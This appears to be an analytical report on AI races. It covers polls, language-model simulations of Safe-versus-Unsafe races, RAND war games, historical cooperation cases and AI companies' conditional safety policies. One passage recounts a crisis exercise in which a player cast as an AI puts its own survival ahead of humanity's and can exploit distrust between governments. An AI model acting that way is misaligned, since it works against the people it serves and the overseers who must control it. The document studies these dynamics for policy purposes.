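Many people want both AI safety and an American lead in AI. In a Change Research survey from March 2025, a majority preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive, and a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's development of AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that 72 percent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 37 percent gave it a 10. Such ratings are weak evidence of what people would sacrifice for the lead, because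 a respondent can give every goal a high score.

Comparing how people rate several goals is more informative. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports a poll from autumn 2026 in which about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about half called promoting technological innovation extremely or very important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar ranking, though the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that advocates responsible AI use, commissioned the survey.

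Respondents also disagree about who is ahead. In a June 2026 survey (Pew Research Center, 2026), 36 percent of Americans thought China had more advanced AI, 12 percent thought the United States did, 18 percent considered them equal and a third were unsure. A question about giving up America's lead therefore means different things to different people. Someone who thinks China is ahead may believe the United States has no lead to lose, or that it urgently needs to catch up.

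Under an agreement with a rival, unlike under domestic rules, the rival would slow down too. The closest poll questions are about international coordination, where support is more modest. In May, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, six in ten Republicans chose independence, and independents split evenly. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 55 percent supported international coordination and 26 percent opposed it, but the question was about common standards with allies. In the same survey, 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported controls on AI exports to adversaries.

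Wording also changed the answers within that survey. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 percent for national-security testing to 78 percent for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. A ban on local data centres won 57 percent support when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but 38 percent when the alternative was data centres with safeguards. A poll that offers only "slow down" or "stay ahead" may therefore understate support for the joint slowdown Amodei proposed, which would preserve the existing order.

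Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86 percent favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. People could hold both views and still refuse an agreement that they expected China to break. To separate distrust from concern over relative advantage, a pollster would have to describe an agreement that the United States and China were certain to keep and vary which country gained more.

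### What these samples can show about executives and officials

None of these participants was choosing on behalf of an AI company or a government. The trade experiments still have some value because they used random assignment, which let them show that learning of a rival's larger gain can lower support for a deal when nothing else about it changes. The direction of that effect may generalise to other people better than its size. The race experiment is harder to generalise from because its participants played a short game with a stranger for small stakes, and about 44 percent of them were from South Africa and 11 percent from Poland.

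Executives might be more patient than people playing a short online game, because they know their rivals, deal with them repeatedly and have boards and lawyers to consult. But they might also be less patient, since they may have reached their positions partly because they like to win. Political scientists asked 509 university students and 92 members of the American policy elite about trade treaties and found similar patterns in both groups. This gives some support for using students in such studies, but the patterns concerned patience and strategic reasoning, not reactions to a rival's gain.

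Officials also have information that survey respondents lack, such as intelligence about whether a rival could turn a lead in AI into a military advantage. In Powell's account, that possibility determines how much relative gains matter. A survey question about trade doesn't mention it, so each respondent has to guess. Officials might therefore accept an unpopular deal if they knew that a lead could do little harm, or refuse a popular one if they knew that it could do serious harm.

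Voters' opinions also matter to officials because voters can punish them for an agreement. A drop of 11 percentage points in support would hurt a president politically for considering a deal that benefits China more, even if the president has an r of zero. It would not necessarily rule out the deal, since the one in Yeung and Quek's experiment still had more support than opposition on average. Company executives do not face this pressure from voters directly. They answer to investors and customers, and these surveys did not measure how either group would react if a company accepted an agreement that helped a competitor more.

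## Simulated races with language models and human experts

Researchers can't put heads of government or chief executives through hundreds of AI races, so they simulate the races. Some use language models as the competitors, and others ask human experts to play companies and governments. With language models, researchers can run the same race many times and change only one detail, but the models may not understand the game. Human experts understand it better, but their games take hours and seldom follow the same course twice.

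### Can a language model follow the race?

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave language models the two-player race that people had played online, in which a company chooses between Safe and faster Unsafe development. They also wrote versions for three to five players. A model can return a valid choice without being able to identify who is ahead or what the choice is worth, so they first tested whether a model could follow the game.

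Researchers put 41 questions about the race to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and varied the wording and format to obtain 685 answers.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff from one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Work out the final result of a race | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a round | 22% |
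| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

The model could state the rules but often failed to track the state of the race. A player must know its position to react sensibly to falling behind, and must be able to calculate an expected payoff to weigh the prize against the risk. Accuracy rose from 52 to 76 percent when the question included the result of the relevant calculation. Rewording a question changed the answer in 12 of 41 pairs, but changed whether the answer was correct in only 3.

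Pham and colleagues compared races between seven models with human play, and Qwen was not one of the seven. More capable models may track the game better, but the audit does not show whether these seven did.

### The same game in different words

Pham and colleagues also had Qwen play the race under eight cover stories, with the same rules and payoffs. In the story about technology, Qwen never chose Unsafe, even when the maximum risk of a setback was only 10 percent. In other stories, it chose Unsafe up to about a third of the time.

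The letters P and Q then replaced the words Safe and Unsafe. Six of the stories led to different choices from a version with no story when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe. The largest gap between a story and the plain version was 34 percentage points over whole races, but only 17 points when the model made a single choice from a saved position. First-round choices were identical, and the gaps appeared later because each choice changes the situation in the next round. Qwen updated the state of the race correctly only 12.5 percent of the time in this test, so its choices are weak evidence about strategy.

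Extra help with arithmetic may change behaviour too. In a separate test, some players saw a card showing how each choice would affect their payoff, progress and risk in the current round. They chose Unsafe 61 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent without the card, although the margins of error overlap. Their average earnings barely changed.

### Similar averages, different reactions

In the main comparison, copies of the same model played each other. The table shows how often each model chose Unsafe in the first five rounds. Pham and colleagues also trained a program to predict each player's next choice from the state of the race. The other columns show how much the program relied on each piece of information.

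| Player | Unsafe choices | Reliance on rival's last move | Reliance on gap between players | Reliance on maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% | 22% |
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% | 27% | 17% |
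| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% | 40% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its rival's last move was a much weaker predictor of its next move. GPT-5-nano and Claude Sonnet 5 also had similar averages, but the best predictor was the gap between players for one and the rival's last move for the other. The averages don't show these differences, which matter for cooperation because reciprocity works only on a rival that responds to what others do.

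These percentages can mislead. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe so rarely that the program was no better than chance at telling its Unsafe choices from its Safe ones. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Because both copies followed this rule, the rival's last move mostly reflected the level of risk, so the 43 percent is not evidence of reciprocity.

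Opus's rule is close to the one that gives two players the highest combined score. With a maximum risk of 10 percent, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 points each, slightly more than the 59 they would get from always choosing Safe. With a maximum of 60 percent, they can expect only 27. But when the risk was high, Opus gave up the large gain from a single Unsafe move against a Safe rival. It may have expected its copy to respond, or just avoided an option labelled Unsafe. The race results are consistent with both explanations.

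The other models responded to risk in different ways. When the maximum risk rose from 10 to 90 percent, Gemini 3 Flash's Unsafe choices fell from 100 to 54 percent, and the other two Gemini models also chose Unsafe less often. GPT-5-nano stayed between 12 and 15 percent, while GPT-5.4-nano fell from 58 to 50 percent and then rose to 57.

People also varied more than any model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, and people used all eleven. All of Opus's games fell into two of the patterns, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Simulating an industry with copies of one model would therefore leave out much of the variety among real competitors. Unusual competitors may matter more than average ones if one reckless company can start a race.

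### More players and assigned personalities

Pham and colleagues ran the larger races with only two models, and neither changed steadily as the number of players grew.

| Unsafe choices | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

These races are a poor test of how the number of players affects cooperation. Each figure comes from 30 races, and adding players also changes the payoffs. The players divide a market worth 4 in each round, and safety costs each of them 1. If everyone plays Safe, each player earns 1 per round in a two-player race, nothing in a four-player race, and −0.2 in a five-player race. A model might therefore behave differently in a larger group because players no longer profit when everyone plays Safe, even if the number of rivals has no direct effect on its choices.

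Instructions about risk had a much larger effect than the number of players. Pham and colleagues gave the simulated executives one of six attitudes, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. The table shows how often players in the larger races chose Unsafe when leading or tied for the lead, and when last.

| Attitude in the prompt | GPT-5-nano, leading | GPT-5-nano, last | GPT-5.4-nano, leading | GPT-5.4-nano, last |
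|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 33% | 84% | 86% |
| Cautious | 6% | 12% | 3% | 0% (9 choices) |
| Intermediate | 41% | 33% | 96% | 91% |
| Risk-seeking | 63% | 50% | 99% | 100% (18 choices) |

Without an assigned attitude, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last, but this may not be a reaction to falling behind. Players who all choose Safe stay tied, and the table counts them all as leaders, so careful races lower the leaders' average risk-taking. With a risk-seeking attitude, the pattern reversed, probably because Unsafe moves put a player in the lead. The human experiment had the same problem.

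In the seven models that Pham and colleagues tested with all six risk attitudes, Unsafe play was between 51 and 98 percentage points higher under the most risk-seeking attitude than under the most cautious. Among people, willingness to gamble in a separate task had almost no relation to Unsafe play. The models were following an instruction, so simulated executives who are described as bold will race.

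One set of prompts came close to changing the relative-gains weight r directly. It described an executive who believed either that rival firms do better through mutual restraint or that they gain only at each other's expense. Pham and colleagues report no results for these prompts. Even a large effect would be hard to interpret, because the models so readily adopted an attitude to risk.

### Experts playing companies and governments

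Human experts in a simulated race can do more than choose between Safe and Unsafe. For example, they can propose a treaty or hack a rival. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. Typically, two teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to fund. All teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have chosen, and a facilitator then decides what happens.

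International agreements emerged repeatedly in these games, as did challenges to their robustness. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that races were destabilising, that cybersecurity was critical and that unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Most formal models leave out theft and sudden crises. Theft can help a laggard catch up without cutting corners on safety, and it makes a lead less valuable to a leader that expects it. The limit of two policy actions is another realistic obstacle to agreement, since a government that uses one on a treaty has only one left for everything else.

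The evidence comes from structured interviews with three senior facilitators recalling almost 200 hours of play, so it cannot establish how often players coordinated or what usually caused an agreement to collapse. Recollections can identify a recurring pattern, but they are a weak basis for estimating percentages, and the facilitators may have remembered collapses more readily than agreements that held quietly. The facilitators also judged the results of players' actions, so their views of how fragile agreements are could have influenced the outcomes they later described.

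The game also assumes a race from the start. It is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and its designers gave the teams separate budgets and measures of power. Because this setup encourages rivalry, the agreements that emerged are more informative than the rivalry. The games are also becoming dated. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the designers struggle to keep up with changes in AI, and all 43 games ended before DeepSeek's release in January 2025 changed American officials' view of China's position.

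### American officials and a Chinese AGI programme

A RAND exercise comes closer to the choice between safety and relative advantage. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs in which participants advised the US president as members of a simulated National Security Council committee. They first learned that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had reached what it considered AGI, and asked for government support.

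Participants disagreed about what to do, depending on which danger worried them more. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American progress or countering China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some American advantage to reach an understanding with China, even though China was already racing in the scenario and the better reply to a racing rival is to race in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

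The larger the advantage participants expected the first country with AGI to gain, the more seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but destabilise relations with China, as Powell's argument predicts. Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such an advantage would last. Better intelligence on that question could therefore make a government more or less worried about relative gains.

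Nobody on the committee played China, so the exercise shows who was willing to seek a deal but not whether the two sides could have agreed on one. It also cannot show that beliefs about first-mover advantage caused the recommendations. An official who already distrusted China might both expect AGI to give it a lasting advantage and favour a harder line.

### How much the scenario decides

Other exercises begin with a disaster that has already happened. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts, in which an AI-generated virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI carries out a cyberattack. These scenarios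 make a shared hazard vivid, whereas Two Moonshots opens with news of a rival's programme. The opening briefing could therefore explain differences in how willing participants are to cooperate.

A shared danger does not remove concern about rivals. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes exercises in which senior German, Dutch and French officials debated whether to share information about a threat only with trusted partners or more broadly, including with potential adversaries. Broader sharing could help contain the danger, but it could also reveal to an adversary what the defenders know.

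The organisers may fix the pace of AI progress as well. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes an exercise with about a dozen players that followed the timetable of *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI surpasses humans by the end of 2027. Adler played the AI, and a roll of the dice determined that it would put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests. A human player in that role can exploit distrust between governments, while a model with a fixed probability of disaster leaves out this risk. But the players could not learn from the exercise whether AI would progress that fast or be that dangerous, because the timetable and the dice had fixed both in advance.

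Language models have also replaced experts in war games. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), an AI team proposed responses to China that the human team had not considered and would probably have adopted if an adviser had suggested them. But the AI team was unreliable at times and sometimes gave incomplete responses. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compares experts with simulated players in a similar crisis, cites earlier findings that language models differ significantly from people in psychological tests. Both exercises used models that are now old, but they suggest that language models are more useful for finding possible moves than for predicting which one a government would choose.

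War games could provide stronger evidence if organisers randomly varied what they told players, as survey experiments do. RAND could run Two Moonshots with several groups, telling half that the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead for a decade and the other half that its rival would catch up within months. If the first half recommended racing much more often, the difference would show that fear of a lasting lead made groups more likely to race. Adding a second team to play China would show whether the two sides could still reach a deal.

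## Historical cases of rivals cooperating or refusing

Unlike players in a war game, governments that bargained with rivals over trade, weapons and technology could not assume that a rival's lead was harmless. Their motives can be hard to tell apart, however.

### Trade codes between allies

Grieco tested his theory on the United States and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. In the Tokyo Round of trade talks, which ended in 1979, governments agreed on six codes to limit non-tariff barriers, which are obstacles to imports other than border taxes. In *Cooperation among Nations*, first published in 1990, Grieco (2018) used new archival material to study how the two sides carried out the codes during the 1980s.

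Both sides stood to gain something from every code. The World Bank, for instance, described the customs valuation code as replacing various national methods of valuing imports with a uniform and neutral system. But some codes worked far better than others. According to Knowt's notes on the book, the Community cooperated where it was content with its share of the gains and resisted where it expected the United States to gain more.

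| Subject of the code | The Community's view of the division | How well the code worked |
|---|---|---|
| Customs valuation | Content | Well |
| Duties to offset foreign subsidies | Content | Well |
| Anti-dumping (imports sold unfairly cheaply) | Content | Moderately |
| Technical standards | Expected the US to gain more | Moderately |
| Government procurement | Expected the US to gain more | Moderately |
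| Subsidies | Expected the US to gain more | Poorly |

The procurement code opened government purchasing to foreign bidders. The European Community resisted extending it to state-owned enterprises because Europe had more of them than the United States and would have opened more of its market than it gained access to. The Community expected this imbalance from a broader code even though, under the existing one, European firms were already winning more business abroad than foreign firms won in the Community.

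The anti-dumping code did only moderately well even though the Community was content with it. Canada, Australia and Argentina blocked a proposal to close a loophole, preferring weak rules for all to a change that would have let the United States and the Community keep their existing systems while barring everyone else from creating similar ones.

Grieco also used the codes to argue that cheating is not the main obstacle to cooperation. If it were, frequent meetings should help, since they make cheating easier to notice and punish. But the committees on subsidies and procurement were the most active and among the least effective. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since a committee may meet often because its members cannot agree.

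A simpler motive, protecting European suppliers, could explain much of the Community's behaviour. Opening state-owned enterprises to American bidders would have taken sales from these suppliers, so they had good reason to lobby against it regardless of how much the Americans gained. In *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, Milner (1992) reviewed Grieco's book with other work of the period and criticised this literature for neglecting domestic politics.

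The later history of the procurement dispute fits both explanations. The Congressional Research Service (1993) reported that by then the Community wanted the code to cover privately owned American utilities and American state and local governments. Meanwhile, a Community directive let European utilities reject bids with less than 50 percent European content. A government that wanted the most sales for its own firms would bargain this way, and so would one that disliked falling behind. In 1994, after years of committee meetings had not settled the dispute, a more even division helped the two sides reach a new agreement, which covered many utilities and regional governments on both sides of the Atlantic.

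If the Community did worry about the gap, its reason cannot have been the danger of attack in Powell's model, since nobody expected a war across the Atlantic. That would support Grieco's reply to Powell that states have other reasons for such worries.

### American policy towards Japanese technology

In the late 1980s the United States worried about Japan, an ally that relied on it for defence but was catching up with its high-technology industries. The political scientist Michael Mastanduno compared American policy on three of those industries in a 1991 article, *Do Relative Gains Matter?* Officials voiced concern about Japan's progress in all three, and that concern shaped policy on fighter aircraft and satellites but did not prevail on high-definition television.

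The aircraft dispute began with a 1988 agreement to develop a Japanese fighter, the FSX, from the American F-16. Both sides stood to benefit, since Japan would get a better aircraft and American companies would get part of the work. Critics in Congress and the Commerce Department objected that Japanese companies would learn enough to compete with American aircraft makers. President George H. W. Bush reopened the deal in 1989, secured about 40 percent of the production work for American companies, and restricted Japan's access to important software. Congress tried to add further conditions, Bush vetoed them, and the Senate came within one vote of overriding the veto.

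Japan had also been buying satellites from its own companies to help them learn the business. The United States threatened trade sanctions, and in 1990 Japan agreed to open its purchases of non-experimental satellites to foreign bidders. American companies, which were well ahead, could expect to win most of those contracts, and Japanese companies lost a protected market in which to catch up.

High-definition television looked like a similar case, because Japan was ahead and the technology had military uses. The Economic Policy Institute (1989) described a Pentagon effort, on national defence grounds, to stop the erosion of American manufacturing in this field and in semiconductors. An industry association asked for more than $1 billion in government support. The White House refused because leading officials opposed aid to particular industries.

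Only the television case required the government to spend heavily to protect its position, and the government refused. In the other two cases, the policy that held Japan back also brought American companies work or sales, so a government with no concern for rank might have chosen it too. This suggests that the concern was real but that officials would not spend much to act on it. However, the refusal does not cleanly measure the relative-gains weight r, because officials who thought subsidies wasteful would have refused them however much they minded Japan's lead. American companies soon ended that lead by developing a digital system that made the Japanese one obsolete.

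### Trading with likely enemies

Japan in the 1980s posed no military threat to the United States. Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, examined rivals that did threaten each other: Britain and Germany before the First World War, and the United States and Japan before the Second. In both cases trade continued for years despite the risk that each side would turn its gains into military strength. The United States restricted exports of aviation fuel and scrap metal to Japan in 1940, but kept selling it oil until the summer of 1941, four years after Japan invaded China.

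Liberman concluded that relative economic gains matter little when there are several great powers. With alliances free to shift, cutting trade with one rival is unlikely to make a state safer. It can also make a dangerous rival more hostile. American officials had feared that an oil embargo would push Japan into seizing oil fields in South-East Asia, and after the United States imposed one, Japan attacked the oil fields and Pearl Harbor. American restraint before 1941 therefore does not show that officials were indifferent to Japan's gains, since they could have been concerned about them and still thought an embargo would be worse.

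Liberman also objected that earlier studies had not separated policies meant to protect a state from policies meant to enrich it. The objection applies to the Tokyo Round and to all three disputes with Japan, where commercial interest and national position mostly favoured the same policy.

Some countries keep trading with each other even after they go to war. In *Sleeping with the Enemy*, Katherine Barbieri and Jack Levy studied seven pairs of states since 1870 and found that in most cases war had no significant effect on trade between them. The sample is small, and a statistical test on a short series of trade figures can miss a real decline. Still, the finding suggests that fear of a rival's gains doesn't always determine policy, because if it did, trade between countries at war should collapse almost every time.

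Mariya Grinberg's *Trade in War* argues that a state at war bans the sale of a product to its enemy when the enemy could turn it to military use quickly enough to matter in the current war and the state would lose little revenue from the ban. If conversion takes too long, the trade continues. It also continues if the lost revenue would seriously damage the state's long-term security, even when the enemy can use the product at once.

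Under Grinberg's distinction, it matters how quickly a rival can turn a lead into harm, as well as how far. A state could accept many agreements with a rival that needed ten years to turn better AI into military power, but not if the rival needed only ten weeks. Armies and companies can use the same models, so advanced AI may be closer to ammunition than to most trade goods in how quickly it can be converted to military use. Liberman's reassurance also applies poorly to AI, because it depends on there being several great powers, and the United States and China are far ahead of other countries.

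### Arms control under a shared danger

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed. In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activity. The authority would inspect every country and punish violators, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and destroyed first. It abstained when a UN commission voted on the plan that December and tested its own bomb in 1949.

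Each order favoured the side that proposed it. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own project while the United States still had bombs, and if the arrangement collapsed, only the Americans would have known how to build more. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have lost its monopoly before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. Neither side could trust the other's promise to carry out the later steps, which is the commitment problem from Powell's model.

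Relative position is thus a plausible reason for the Baruch Plan's failure, but there are others. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager 2022) attributes the Soviet refusal to the plan's strict monitoring and sanctions. Stalin ran a secretive state and might have rejected foreign inspectors even if nuclear weapons had given nobody an advantage. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, he had also ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, so he may never have intended to accept any plan that stopped it.

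Seventeen years later the two governments, together with Britain, agreed on a narrower measure. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Radioactive fallout from tests was a shared hazard because it reached people everywhere, including those in the country that carried out the test. Other countries could detect most of the forbidden tests from a distance. A complete ban had failed because underground tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes, so verification would have required on-site inspections. The United States wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

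American critics of the treaty did argue about its effect on the country's relative position. The Soviet Union had tested much larger bombs, and a ban on atmospheric tests would make it hard for the United States to catch up, but the United States had more experience with underground tests. President Kennedy won over the military chiefs by promising a vigorous underground programme and readiness to resume atmospheric tests if the Soviet Union broke the treaty. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

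The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty removed most of the fallout from nuclear testing but barely slowed the arms race, and the United States and the Soviet Union both carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The two rivals could cooperate because the treaty reduced the shared danger without requiring them to give up much of the competition. France and China refused to sign, but they were too far behind for the two leading powers to refuse because of their absence. AI developers have a comparable option only where a safety measure barely slows them down. Pacing development is different because it directly limits what they are competing over.

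The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and possession of a whole class of weapons but did not require inspections. Trager explains that some powerful countries thought these weapons less effective than others they had, which made monitoring less essential. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. Concern over relative position may even have favoured the ban. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads had little use for biological weapons and good reason to keep poorer countries from acquiring them as a cheap substitute.

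The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russian President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The Soviet violation was cheating, which inspections might have deterred or revealed. An unequal division of gains cannot have been the problem, because the convention treated both superpowers alike. Fear also motivated at least some of those involved. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme's main organisation, later wrote that he had believed the United States was cheating too.

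Trager sees some value in the convention. Few states have since claimed to possess biological weapons, and a scientist could not openly admit to working on them. Trager also concedes that nobody can be sure which weapons states would have built without the convention.

Trager concludes more broadly that arms control generally fails to happen when it would limit "the power of the powerful". The test ban and the biological convention both fit this pattern. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a partial exception, because the United States and Britain scrapped existing battleships and cancelled others under construction. But the treaty also fixed the ranking of the navies, allowing the United States and Britain equal tonnage in large warships and Japan three-fifths as much. Japan accepted the lower rank but announced its withdrawal in 1934. Amodei's joint slowdown would also preserve the existing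 ranking of the competitors. Such an agreement can reassure the leaders and still be hard to sustain, because a laggard that grows stronger has more and more reason to leave.

### Sharing nuclear safety techniques

The closest historical parallel to sharing AI safety research is American help with the safety of other countries' nuclear weapons. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines this history. The main technology involved was the permissive action link, an electronic lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. A state has a selfish reason to give an enemy these locks, because an unauthorised launch by that enemy could destroy the state that shared them.

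In the early 1960s American officials told their Soviet counterparts about the locks and described the idea in public. Soviet engineers could develop their own locks once they knew the principle, so the Americans did not have to hand over a device or a warhead design. The United States helped its most dangerous rival within months of the Cuban missile crisis, at almost no risk to its own secrets.

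After the Soviet Union collapsed, cooperation became much closer. American and Russian weapons scientists visited one another's laboratories, and the United States supplied equipment for protecting warheads and nuclear material. But when China sought help with locks in the 1990s, the United States declined. It also withheld locks from Pakistan after 2001, although it provided training, fences and detection equipment for Pakistan's nuclear sites.

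Ding's explanation is that a simple technique can be shared by describing it, but a more complex one depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that experts have but cannot fully write down, so they have to work alongside the people they are helping. An advanced lock is built deep into a warhead, so advice on fitting one could reveal how the adviser's own warheads work or help the recipient improve its design. The recipient also has reason to be suspicious, because a foreign lock might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon. Experts who have worked together for years can better judge what is safe to discuss.

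These cases do not fit a simple theory of relative gains. China in the 1990s was far weaker than the Soviet Union had been in 1962, so the United States had less to fear from helping China catch up, yet it refused to help. Ding's explanation is that the United States would have had to reveal more to help China. Another is that a Soviet accident threatened the United States more, since the Soviet arsenal was much larger. Politics and law also mattered. Accusations of Chinese nuclear espionage ended exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories in the late 1990s, and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty restricts how the United States may help Pakistan's weapons programme. Ding's explanation is plausible, but with so few cases it is hard to separate from the others.

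Civilian nuclear work with China was easier for a time. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that after the political opening of the early 1970s, China was a latecomer eager to learn and the United States was pre-eminent and eager to resume collaboration. A very large lead can make sharing feel safe. In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. By 2026, strategic competition had derailed official engagement on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear threats, though experts from both countries still met at the centre that July. The danger of nuclear theft and the methods for preventing it had changed little since 2016, so the official breakdown is fairly good evidence that rivalry itself can stop cooperation on safety. It does not show whether the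 governments feared each other's gains or simply found cooperation with a rival politically embarrassing.

### Missing cases and the differences with AI

All these cases left a record because someone made an offer. A government that expects a rival to refuse, or that would itself refuse any deal, may never raise the subject, which leaves historians nothing to study. The recorded cases may therefore understate how often concern over relative advantage prevents cooperation. Scholars who look for such concern introduce the opposite bias, because they tend to choose disputes in which officials complained about a rival's gains and overlook the many routine agreements in which nobody did. Nobody can say which bias is larger.

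Private companies hold most of the knowledge about AI, which was not true of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy's officials could decide on their own to tell Moscow about nuclear weapon locks because the government owned the technology. A government that wanted to share an AI safety technique today might first have to obtain it from a company, and the company could object that its American competitors would learn it too. But companies can publish a technique without waiting for diplomats, and a rival can then use it without close contact between experts.

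AI also changes faster than rivals usually reach agreements. The test ban came seventeen years after the Baruch Plan, and it took fifteen years to get from the procurement dispute to a broader agreement. A lock designed in the 1960s remained useful for as long as the warhead did, but a safety method for one generation of AI models may not work on the next. If it doesn't, sharing it once would not be enough, and experts would need the continuing contact that Ding found hardest to arrange between rivals.

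The greatest difference may be that a nuclear lock does not make a bomb more powerful, while a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to a company or an army. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites the locks as a precedent for keeping competitors safer, but warns that helping China make its AI safer could also advance its capabilities. It suggests that it may be safer to discuss risk management and incident reporting than technical matters. This would protect the American lead but leave out technical methods that some safety problems may require. Which methods rivals could share without advancing each other's capabilities is a technical question that cannot be settled from the nuclear cases.

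## What AI companies have done

The written safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set out what each company would do if a rival took less care. Each company has made some of its safeguards depend on what other developers do.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards a model needs before release and, for the most dangerous models, during development. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It promises to first confirm rigorously that the risks have changed, and to announce any adjustment. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

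The exception applies only once a rival has released something, so fear of what a rival might do is not enough to invoke it. This may no longer be OpenAI's rule. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese news report, mentions that in November 2026 OpenAI published a new framework for managing safety throughout a model's life.

Anthropic has widened the exceptions in its Responsible Scaling Policy over time, as GovAI researchers Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The original 2023 version allowed looser safeguards only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed them if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic had promised strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals did not match them, but since a February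 2026 rewrite it has promised weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, contains three commitments that depend on competitors. They refer to "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

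| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case | To match or exceed their reduction of risk, with delays if necessary |
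| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race where even one competitor is careless or secretive. This gap matters because close races are especially dangerous in several of the formal models. When Anthropic is ahead, it promises to use up its lead on safety work, but it does not promise to fall behind. The policy leaves Anthropic free to pause in other cases, and the company writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

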